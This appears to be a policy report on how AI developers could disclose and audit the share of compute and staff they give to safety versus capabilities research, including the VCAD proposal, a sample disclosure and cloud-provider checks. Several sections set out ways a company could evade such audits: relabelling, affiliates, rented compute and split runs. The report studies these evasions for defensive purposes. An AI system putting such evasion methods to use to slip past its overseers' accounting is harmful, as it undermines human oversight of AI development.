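These cases also all come from OpenAI, so they can't show that it treats safety worse than its competitors do. OpenAI attracted this scrutiny partly because it published a percentage and gave its teams prominent names. A developer that promises no percentage can refuse the same requests without breaking a public commitment, and one that never names a safety team can't face headlines about closing it. When Anthropic transferred product engineers in August 2026, the move sounded like an increase in safety work, but outsiders are just as unsure how much that work changed.

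## Separating safety compute from capabilities compute

OpenAI's pledge reserved compute for safety research but didn't limit what the company did with the rest. Proposals from late 2026 would cap the share of compute that goes to capability research or set a minimum share for safety research. Under either rule, a company gains by labeling capability research as safety research. Suppose Larkfield uses 25 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 70 for customers. A new law caps capability research at 15 percent of compute and requires at least 10 percent for safety research. Larkfield could move 10 units from capability research to safety research, or it could keep doing the same work and relabel 10 units of capability research as safety research. Either way, it would report 15 percent for each.

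Anthropic has a voluntary rule that depends on the boundary between safety and capabilities work. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, so a project labeled as safety can use the new model two weeks earlier. The blogger objects that Anthropic itself decides which work belongs in each category.

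### What an auditor has to establish

Lifland proposes audited reports, which he calls verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), that would show how a company divides its compute, for example between AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers. He sees them as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability.

Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs VCAD, even if the rule itself doesn't mention compute. If a law required approval before each large training run, a company could obey it in the data centres that inspectors know about and train without approval elsewhere. Auditors therefore have to establish that the company used its known compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. Lifland would like the results to be public but doesn't consider this essential.

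He also wants the reports to cover experiments as well as large training runs. If a law delayed only the training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could apply them all at once when it got permission to train. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang". Pistillo and his co-authors cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every nine months. At that rate, a training run after an 18-month delay would achieve what would have taken four times as much compute at the start.

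### From a log of jobs to a published share

Dean and Larsen describe how VCAD could work in four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and verification.

The company first builds a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, in GPU-hours. Every entry lists the user, the type of chip and the time. For an R&D job, the company also records the code and datasets, any agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches ten experiments, an auditor can trace all ten back to the request. For inference, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

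Monitoring jobs have links to the work they monitor. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, a misuse classifier processes 41 million tokens, the same number as in one of the customer entries. An auditor could compare linked entries like these to check whether a monitor covered all of a customer's use.

In the second step, the company converts GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The largest job in the sample log used 96,000 GB200 GPU-hours, or about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work includes experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference for any of these purposes. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips on standby, downtime and new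 racks not yet in use.

The first column below gives the result for Dean and Larsen's imaginary company. Their second example shows the same company after it moves compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% (implied) |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
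| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Headline share for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The headline figures count customer use that the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it, as capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen describe this 2 percent as part of serving customers, but the column adds up to 100 only if the 2 percent is separate from the 19 percent, in which case customers use 21 percent in all.

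The classifiers' share nearly triples in the second example, mainly because the company serves more customers. Classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as customers do in both columns, so the company probably isn't checking requests more carefully. The share for research outside the capabilities category also nearly triples, from 4 to 11 percent, which is a better sign of a change in priorities.

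The two columns include idle chips in the total, which leaves a loophole if a cap is based on the same total. Suppose Larkfield has 100 units of compute and a 15 percent cap. If it adds 40 units and leaves them switched off, its total rises to 140 units and its limit rises from 15 units to 21. A cap on the share of compute in use would prevent this.

Total compute also grows, so a constant share allows more capabilities work each year. If a company cut its capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent while its total compute tripled every year, its capabilities compute would return to its original level in about 16 months. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use the time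 to set up something more durable.

In the third step, the company publishes its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and chip-conversion ratios. The report also estimates the error rate, lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, weighted toward those that use more compute. In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would start by including these reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move them to a channel with stronger penalties for misreporting.

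### What counts as a capabilities activity

Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They don't think the exact wording matters much, as long as a company can't greatly improve its models' capabilities with compute that falls outside the definition.

Westover and Sheffield offer a more detailed definition of "capabilities activities", with three aims. Restricting compute for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still have this effect if companies adjust their work or describe it differently to avoid it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on which activities count, even if they disagree about how much each one contributes to capabilities.

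The simplest definition that meets all three aims would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude outside access, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would probably count as narrow safety work, and a new payment page for a chatbot as narrow product development.

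If experts find it too hard to judge which safety and product work is narrow, Westover and Sheffield would consider counting safety work, product work or both as capabilities activities. This would reduce disputes, but if safety work were counted, a cap would restrict safety research too. In Dean and Larsen's second example, counting all the other R&D as capabilities would raise the capabilities share from 20 to 31 percent without any change in the company's work.

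In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. If Larkfield has a 15 percent cap and wrongly counts 3 units of safety work towards it, only 12 units are left for actual capabilities research, and progress is slower than the law intended. If it wrongly leaves out 3 units of capabilities research, it can use 18 units and progress is faster than intended, which is the worse mistake for people who want to slow AI progress. The same preference would help enforce a minimum share for safety, because Larkfield couldn't count doubtful projects towards it.

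However, over-counting may discourage useful safety work. Suppose Larkfield has 1 unit left under its cap and can use it for pure capability research or for a safety project that might also improve the model. Both now count equally against the cap, so Larkfield has a commercial reason to choose the capability research.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose Larkfield uses 2 units of compute on interpretability research. In March, its researchers find that the model learns almost nothing from a tenth of its training data. In July, engineers drop that data and train the next model with a tenth less compute. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the project counts as capabilities work because it had a positive effect on capabilities, but Larkfield published its March figures before anyone knew about this effect.

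Larkfield could classify a project by what experts would expect from it at the start, then reclassify it once engineers begin to test the finding in training. The March work could then stay in the safety total, and the July tests would count towards the cap. This would be more practical than restating the March figures, because if Larkfield restated its figures after every useful discovery, none of them would be final.

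This case also tests Westover and Sheffield's view that it hardly matters how a definition classifies work that uses very little compute. If training takes 30 units, the 2-unit project saves 3 units on the next model and perhaps more on later ones. Its classification barely affects the reported shares, but the finding could noticeably speed up progress. The cap still has some effect, because Larkfield needs capped compute to test and use the finding.

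Reinforcement learning that trains a model to follow instructions has a safety benefit, because it makes the model less likely to do things its users don't want. It also makes the model a better coding assistant, which Larkfield's researchers can use to build the next model, so Dean and Larsen's rule would put this training in the capabilities category. Training a model only to refuse dangerous requests more plausibly counts as a narrow safety activity.

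Developers may combine safety and capabilities training in one run. Suppose Larkfield uses 10 units of compute on a run, 8 for instruction-following and 2 for refusals. If it has to classify the run as a whole, all 10 units count towards the cap. If it trains the refusals separately, it might count only 8. Larkfield then has a reason to split the run even if combined training produces a safer model. An auditor could instead use the datasets in the log to divide the compute of a combined run, but would need a rule for doing so.

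Evaluations can also change category after a company has run them. Suppose Larkfield uses 1 unit in May to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, then 6 units in August for reinforcement learning on the same 500 test problems. The August run is capabilities work because Larkfield is training a more capable model. The May test is less clear because it only measured the model at the time. Under Westover and Sheffield's approach, Larkfield could count the test as capabilities work if in doubt, and a single unit would make little difference.

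The classification matters more if the test produces training data. Larkfield could have the model attempt each problem thousands of times, save the successful attempts and train on them later. Most of the compute would then be used to generate data, even though the job appeared in the log as an evaluation. For inference jobs, Dean and Larsen's log has a field for whether the output feeds into training. R&D jobs have no such field, so an auditor would have to look for the same data in later training jobs. The sample log includes an R&D job that lists an evaluation script alongside a set of reinforcement learning environments, so an auditor would need to ask whether that job only tested the model.

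### How a company could defeat the audit

Dean and Larsen identify seven possible attacks on the process. Five occur at the logging stage, before a job reaches the database. The other two, external compute and misclassified capabilities work, worry them most.

External compute can come from a secret data centre, but Lifland points out that a company could also have another firm's model do its AI R&D. Suppose Larkfield is at its cap and pays a competitor for 10 units of inference to write and test training code. The competitor correctly reports the 10 units as serving customers, and Larkfield correctly reports that its own chips did no additional capabilities work. Neither disclosure shows that Larkfield used 10 more units for capabilities research.

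Larkfield could also disguise capability research as customer use. An affiliate could buy access to Larkfield's model like any other customer, do the research with it and send the results back. If Larkfield had agreed not to retain the affiliate's data, the log would contain no transcripts for an auditor to read. The auditor would still see the account and how many tokens it used, so unusually heavy use by a small, unfamiliar customer might attract attention.

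Random sampling could expose misclassified work. If a fraction q of the compute for non-capabilities projects is really capabilities work, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one mislabelled project is about

1 − (1 − q)³⁰

The chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project is then 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, 79 percent for a twentieth and 45 percent for a fiftieth. A company that mislabelled a fiftieth might escape notice in one report, but probably not in 26 reports a year. Someone still has to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and sampling can't find work that the company never logged.

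Executives might also lie, or employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Dean and Larsen still expect the reports to make companies check themselves more thoroughly, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure their published statements were true.

They judge the basic four-step method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have much stronger reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. The figure comes from reasoning about how companies might attack the system and how auditors could respond, not from a trial at a company. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

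How much a 6 percent error matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. If a company reports 15 percent for capabilities and the error is 6 percent of that figure, the true share could be 15.9 percent. If the error is 6 percentage points of all compute, the true share could be 21 percent, which is 40 percent more capabilities compute than the company reported. With the exponents in Tadepalli's model, the extra compute would make software progress about 16 percent faster.

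An error of 6 percentage points would be a more serious problem when measuring the share of compute used for safety. Before the reallocation, Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses only 4 percent of its compute for other R&D, including safety research, so an auditor with that margin of error couldn't be sure it did any safety research at all. Verification precise enough to enforce a cap on capabilities work might be too imprecise to enforce a small minimum for safety.

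### Confidentiality and the cost of slowing down

The log would contain code, datasets and transcripts that a developer has good reason to hide from competitors, and an auditor would need to see enough of them to classify the jobs. The public report could reveal much less, since its sample of project descriptions leaves out capabilities projects and the developer would not have to reveal new training methods.

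Companies may still withhold details that readers need. Some critics thought METR's study of Anthropic lacked empirical rigour. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, attributes this largely to Anthropic's heavy redactions in the public version. VCAD reports could draw the same criticism if companies heavily redacted the project descriptions.

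The newsletter also objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as harmful. It supports rules to keep people in control of AI development, but presents this as a narrower problem than the use of AI in research. A broad definition of capabilities activities would restrict much research that people still control.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI progress "should not be taken lightly", because society might have to wait longer for benefits such as new cures for diseases. In the second part of their analysis, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, especially if governments regulate badly.

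Fist and colleagues do support preparing for pacing. If it becomes necessary, they would first define when automated AI R&D is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This resembles Dean and Larsen's reallocation, but Fist and colleagues want to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Westover and Sheffield would accept a wider category to make evasion harder. If a company develops a more efficient training method for a medical model, the narrower approach might not cover it, but the wider one probably would because the method could also improve a frontier model.

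Fist and colleagues also want any policy to have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks of automated R&D turn out to be small. Logging and disclosure could meet this condition more easily than a cap because they don't prevent any research. They would still cost money, and they could disadvantage a cautious company that counted every doubtful project as capabilities work if its competitors didn't.

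Another possible restriction is a deployment lag, which bars a company from using a model for AI R&D until the model is a certain number of months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Leaving political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. A lag still requires a boundary between safety and capabilities research if safety research is exempt, as it is under Anthropic's 14-day rule.

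### A model of committing compute to safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study the trade-offs of devoting a share of compute to safety research. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each advance in capability is delayed. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts.

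At the start, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The speed of capability progress depends on the square root of the compute used for it, so halving the research share reduces the speed by about 29 percent. Safety research also has diminishing returns. If s is its share of compute, the rate at which it produces useful knowledge, relative to the rate at 5 percent, is

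y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 0.05)

The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces all later risks.

The regulator can take compute for safety from customers or from capability research. If the compute comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the original dates. If it comes from research, safety researchers have more time before each advance, but the laboratory also spends longer with dangerous systems, and customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main example, customers give up services worth about two months of average use during the period. At a constant rate, this would allow a safety share of up to 14.8 percent. Doing more of the safety work early reduces the probability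 of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate of the actual risk. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

Gan also considers a regulator that must fix the shares before it knows how productive safety research will be. Among the rules he tests, committing early does only slightly worse than choosing the best constant shares once that productivity is known. This result holds only if safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the regulator learns something important by waiting, because the amount of spillover changes the downside of each allocation.

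In a simplified example, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as half a unit of capability research, and the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 15 percent by taking compute from serving customers. The effective capability compute rises from 52.5 to 57.5 units, and progress becomes about 5 percent faster. Without the spillover, the pace would not change. If the extra 10 units come from capability research instead, progress slows by about 5 percent with the spillover and 11 percent without it.

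Gan assumes that the regulator can observe how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the allocation, and that the laboratory has no private goals. In the model, the laboratory therefore cannot relabel its compute, and VCAD would have to provide much of what Gan assumes.

Whether safety compute should come from capability research or from customers also depends on how a company classifies its compute. Gan finds that taking it from capability research becomes the smaller sacrifice once that research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, even if customers could use all the compute this frees at the end of the period. He notes that in one frontier laboratory's accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the laboratory is above the 64 percent threshold. But those uses can also include safety research, monitoring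 and idle chips. If the figure is exactly 73 percent and these three account for more than 9 percentage points of it, capability research uses less than 64 percent, and taking compute from customers becomes the smaller sacrifice.

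## Rules for consistent and checkable disclosure

Governments and investors rely on reported figures for carbon emissions, research staff, profits and content moderators. An organisation could improve any of these figures by changing what it counts, so regulators or standard-setters have written rules to limit this. Some of these rules could apply to AI developers almost unchanged.

### Restating earlier figures

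Many companies calculate their greenhouse gas emissions under the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, last revised in 2004. They choose a base year to compare later emissions with, and they must have a policy for recalculating that year's emissions. They must recalculate after a structural change (such as buying a business or outsourcing an activity that produces emissions), a change of method or data, or the discovery of an error, if the effect is significant. Ordinary growth doesn't require a recalculation, and neither does buying a plant that did not exist in the base year.

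This rule would expose one of the tricks available to Larkfield, the invented developer. Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 employees in year 1, including 100 safety researchers and 500 people in customer support, data labelling and office services. In year 2 it has 2,000 employees and moves 1,100 of these support jobs to a contractor. Its 90 safety researchers then make up 10 percent of the remaining 900 employees, the same share as in year 1. Under the emissions rule, Larkfield would also remove the 500 support workers from year 1, which raises that year's share to 20 percent and shows that the share has halved. The *Corporate Standard* lets a company skip the recalculation if it keeps reporting the outsourced emissions as indirect ones. Larkfield could likewise skip it if it kept counting the contractor's staff.

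The standard's weakness is that it lets each company define "significant". The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, sets its threshold at 5 percent. A threshold must also apply to the combined effect of small changes. When Larkfield's 22 managers each relabelled five people as safety staff, they more than doubled the count. But the first change raised it only from 90 to 95, less than 6 percent, and none of the changes would reach a 10 percent threshold if the company tested them separately.

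Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has also required many companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, one using the average emissions of the local grid and the other accounting for contracts and certificates for renewable power. Companies can still choose which figure to advertise, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple led with the lower one. Because these companies also reported grid-based figures, the Guardian was able to estimate in 2024 that the data centres they owned had emitted 7.62 times as much in 2020 to 2022 as the official figures showed.

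US securities rules address this problem of prominence. Companies often publish their own profit measures, which leave out certain costs. Regulation G requires them to reconcile such a measure with the nearest standard one, and Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K requires filings to give the standard measure equal or greater prominence. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have warned that a company may mislead investors if it excludes a type of cost that it included last year. The company should disclose and explain the change, and may have to recalculate earlier figures.

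These rules cover financial measures, so they wouldn't apply to a safety share of compute. But SEC guidance from 2020 extends similar principles to other metrics that companies use to explain their results. If a company changes its method, it should consider disclosing the difference, the reasons and the effect on earlier figures, where these are material. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is now a listed company, so the guidance matters more.

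Companies can still put costs in the wrong category. In 2023 the IT services company DXC Technology paid $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had wrongly classed tens of millions of dollars of expenses as costs of a merger and related transactions, which raised a profit measure that excluded those costs. The SEC found that DXC had no adequate policy for deciding which expenses belonged in the category. Without a written rule for classifying projects, an AI developer could make the same mistake even if it reconciled its old and new safety shares perfectly.

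### Counting people

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international standard for research statistics, recommends that countries collect both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) for research staff. It defines FTE as the hours a person or group works on research over a period, usually a year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. The manual includes contractors who are fully integrated into an organisation's research, but records them separately from employees.

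The manual has made countries' figures more comparable, but when a country adopts it, the resulting shift in its figures can look like a real change. China's reported number of researchers fell from about 1.59 million in 2008 to 1.15 million in 2009, mainly because China adopted the manual's definition of a researcher. The OECD's tables mark the break, but figures for earlier years still use the old definition, so readers can't calculate growth across the break.

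Companies have more reason to stretch a definition when money depends on it. The UK gives companies tax relief on research spending, and its tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7 percent of the relief in 2020–21. A cap on capabilities work would give AI developers a similar reason to classify some of that work as safety.

American rules on headcount are much looser than those in the *Frascati Manual*. Under Item 101(c) of Regulation S-K, a listed company must describe its workforce, including the number of people it employs, to the extent that this is material to understanding the business. The rule doesn't require a standard breakdown by type of work or a count of contractors. Leaving out contractors can greatly reduce the reported headcount. The New York Times reported that in March 2019 Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 full-time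 employees.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a rule on safety staff. Article 42 requires very large online platforms to report every six months on the human resources they dedicate to content moderation in the EU, broken down by official language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and training, and publish indicators of accuracy. In the first reports, in late 2023, X reported 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. Comparisons between platforms are unreliable because the Act doesn't specify whether to count people or working time, and a moderator who works in two languages can appear under both.

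Comparisons over time were more useful. X's next report showed almost 20 percent fewer moderators, and the number of EU languages they covered had fallen from 11 to seven. The European Commission cited both changes in May 2024 when it demanded more information from the company. Although the count was crude, the regulator could notice the cut because X had to repeat the count.

### Ten rules for AI developers

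Statements about safety resources are often too vague to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to the risks of AI, but he gave no unit, period or total.

More specific figures can also be ambiguous. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens had already moved from technical teams and more than 100 others would follow. InfoCom also lists monitoring and safeguards among their new tasks. If 50 people moved on 1 December and 110 more will move on 1 February, the transfers raise the safety headcount at the end of December by 50 but add only about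 4 FTE to that year's safety work.

The rules below would prevent the main shifts in definition. The last column gives the closest existing rule, where there is one.

| Rule | What it prevents | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish definitions with a date and version number | Widening "safety" without telling readers | GHG Protocol's recalculation policy |
| After a change, give both years on both definitions | Using a new definition to keep a share level | SEC guidance on changed measures |
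| Give the amount behind every share | Hiding growth or cuts behind a steady percentage | Digital Services Act staff counts |
| Cover whole periods, without gaps | Publishing only the best week | Six-monthly reports under the same Act |
| Include contractors, affiliates and rented compute | Moving work out of the count | GHG Protocol on outsourcing |
| Publish a chip conversion table | Hiding faster chips behind level GPU-hours | Conversion of other gases to carbon dioxide equivalents |
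| Fix one rule for dual-purpose work | Counting each project whichever way looks better | SEC guidance on consistent treatment |
| Count FTE by task | Changing the figure by renaming or moving a team | *Frascati Manual* |
| Report AI agents separately from people | Inflating staff figures, or hiding how much work agents do | None |
| State an error range | Presenting small differences as real changes | The 30 percent margin in the EU's rules on FLOP |

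The first two rules need a common threshold, because a company that sets its own could choose one high enough to avoid restating anything. Regulators could require a restatement whenever changes since the last one have together moved a figure by at least 5 percent of its value. A new activity, such as Larkfield's monitoring of AI agents, would count as zero in the years before it began, just as the GHG Protocol doesn't add a new plant's emissions to earlier years.

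The safest rule is to report dual-purpose work on its own line and count it as capabilities work in the headline figure. Readers who prefer to split it can then recalculate the figure. The definition also needs worked examples to show which projects count as dual-purpose, and the company should apply each example to every later case of the same kind.

Compute is a better unit for agents than headcount or FTE because a company can't change it by relabelling the agents. But it doesn't measure how much useful work they do, since a more efficient model may do the same job with half the compute.

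### A sample disclosure

Larkfield could report on its second year as follows. All the figures are invented except the chip conversion, which comes from Epoch AI. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalent hours.

| Larkfield resource report, year 2 | |
|---|---|
| Company and period | Larkfield and every company it controls, 1 January to 31 December, all weeks |
| Definition 1 | Safety means safety research |
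| Definition 2, from 1 July | Adds monitoring of AI agents, information security and content moderation, after a merger of teams |
| Compute boundary | 600 owned, 2,250 rented and 150 used by affiliates; excludes $4 million of access to other companies' models for R&D |
| Chip conversion | H100 = 1, GB200 = 2.53, from listed 8-bit speeds; 470 million H100 hours and 1,000 million GB200 hours |
| Dual-purpose work | Counts as capabilities work if staff expect it to improve capabilities, or begin to use it for that purpose |
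| Staff time | Survey of all staff in four separate weeks |
| Outside check | Auditor reclassified 3 of 60 sampled projects; use of 12 million hours by one affiliate remains unexplained |

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Error range, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All compute** | **1,000** | **3,000** | 2,970–3,030 |
| Serving customers | 420 | 1,290 | |
| Capabilities R&D | 400 | 1,200 | |
| Dual-purpose R&D | 50 | 120 | 90–160 |
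| Safety research | 60 | 90 | 80–105 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 0 | 90 | 85–95 |
| Idle | 70 | 210 | |
| Safety share of compute, definition 1 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.7–3.5% |
| Safety share of compute, definition 2 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.5–6.7% |
| Compute used by agents for R&D (included above) | 0 | 300 | |
| Of which safety research | 0 | 30 | |
| **All staff (FTE)** | **1,100** | **2,500** | |
| Of which contractors and fellows | 100 | 500 | |
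| Safety research (FTE) | 110 | 100 | 85–115 |
| Of which people who spend at least half their time on it | 100 | 80 | |
| Security and moderation (FTE) | 100 | 250 | 230–270 |
| Safety share of staff, definition 1 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 3.4–4.6% |
| Safety share of staff, definition 2 | 19.1% | 14.0% | 12.6–15.4% |

A reader can see that compute for safety research grew by 50 percent while the company's total tripled. If Larkfield had counted monitoring and all dual-purpose work as safety, it could have reported a safety share of 10 percent instead of 3 percent. The conversion table also shows that most of the growth in total compute came from faster chips, since GPU-hours rose by only 47 percent, from 1 billion to 1.47 billion.

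Safety research appears to have fallen from 110 to 100 FTE, but the error range on the later figure is 85 to 115, so it may not have fallen. Its share of staff fell by much more than the possible error.

### Cloud providers' records

Someone outside Larkfield would have to check these figures, and the companies that rent chips to Larkfield already have some of the evidence. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers keep records for regulators and verify some of what their customers report. Heim and colleagues think the billing information and basic technical data that providers already have are probably enough to measure how much compute a job used and to distinguish some kinds of work, such as large-scale training and inference.

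Larkfield's providers could check the 2,250 million rented hours, the types of chip and perhaps roughly how the hours were divided between training and serving customers. They couldn't separate the 90 million hours of safety research from the 1,200 million of capabilities research. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider without direct access to the customer's code and data can't currently verify what data a job used or whether it ran a particular evaluation. More secure computing services might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest.

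The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is similarly optimistic about the coarse figures, listing the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. It suggests audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms built into the hardware.

Some compute has no independent provider. Larkfield owns the chips behind 600 million of its hours, and Google DeepMind mostly uses chips that belong to its parent company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal providers, so a company couldn't avoid them by describing its use as internal. But a regulator would have less reason to trust records from the developer's own corporate group.

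A company can also divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only a part. An analysis in War on the Rocks treats such split training runs as a problem of accounting and attribution rather than of finding a hidden data centre. Suppose Larkfield's affiliate rents its 150 million hours in its own name. Even if every provider's records were accurate, a regulator who added up the contracts under the name Larkfield would miss 5 percent of the company's compute, which is more than it uses for safety research. For the regulator to count those hours, providers would have to record who controls each large customer, as banks do.

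No American law requires this for domestic customers. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, began to introduce identity checks and reporting for foreign customers who trained large models. The Institute for Progress recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the industry set up a consortium to prototype verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

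### Embedded evaluators and auditors

Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, and their tasks would include monitoring how it allocates compute. They could examine the projects that cloud providers see only as chip time. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

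The arrangement is voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, was still settling its access and reporting with Anthropic.

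OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. But a contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a developer could classify its compute shares as confidential, evaluators might verify the figures without the public seeing them.

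Disclosures are also hard to check when evaluators have limited access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in, but thinks they are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who can interview staff but not open the compute log could check whether a monitoring system exists, but not whether it used 90 million hours.

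State audit laws come less close to covering these figures. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. If auditors in Illinois check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will check a resource figure only where the developer has included one. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. That could make auditors more trustworthy, but it would not require developers to count anything more.

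Proposals for better audits also tend to focus on matters other than staff numbers. The full title of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) refers to third-party assessment of "safety and security practices". An auditor could confirm that Larkfield's practices are sound without learning how many people carry them out. The audit of a listed company's accounts wouldn't check staff numbers either, because it covers the financial statements and not the employee numbers elsewhere in the filing.

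| Possible check | Total compute | Safety share of compute | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Rented part | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | If the company gives access | If the company gives access | If the company gives access |
| Audits against a developer's framework | If the framework includes it | If the framework includes it | If the framework includes it |
| Audit of financial accounts | Partly, as spending | No | No |
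| Proposed audited compute reports (VCAD) | Yes | Yes | No |

### What new federal laws would require

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the proposal in detail. They would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could limit the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators. Neither that summary nor the one in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) includes a duty to publish compute shares or staff numbers among the principles.

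This fits the pacing Amodei prefers. Hot Air reports that he would rather have an agency block models that are too capable for their safeguards than cap compute. An agency can test a model without knowing how the company divides its chips, but to enforce a block it would still need the verified inventory of compute that Lifland proposes. The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would probably exempt safety work, so it would need the same boundary as Anthropic's 14-day rule.

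The Decoder reports that an earlier Anthropic proposal, published with an essay by Amodei, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Suppose a developer above the compute threshold earns $300 million and spends $1.05 billion on research, including $60 million on running its own models for its engineers. If it reclassified that $60 million as a general business cost, its reported research spending would fall to $990 million and the law would no longer cover it. A spending threshold therefore needs the same fixed definitions and company boundary as a safety share.

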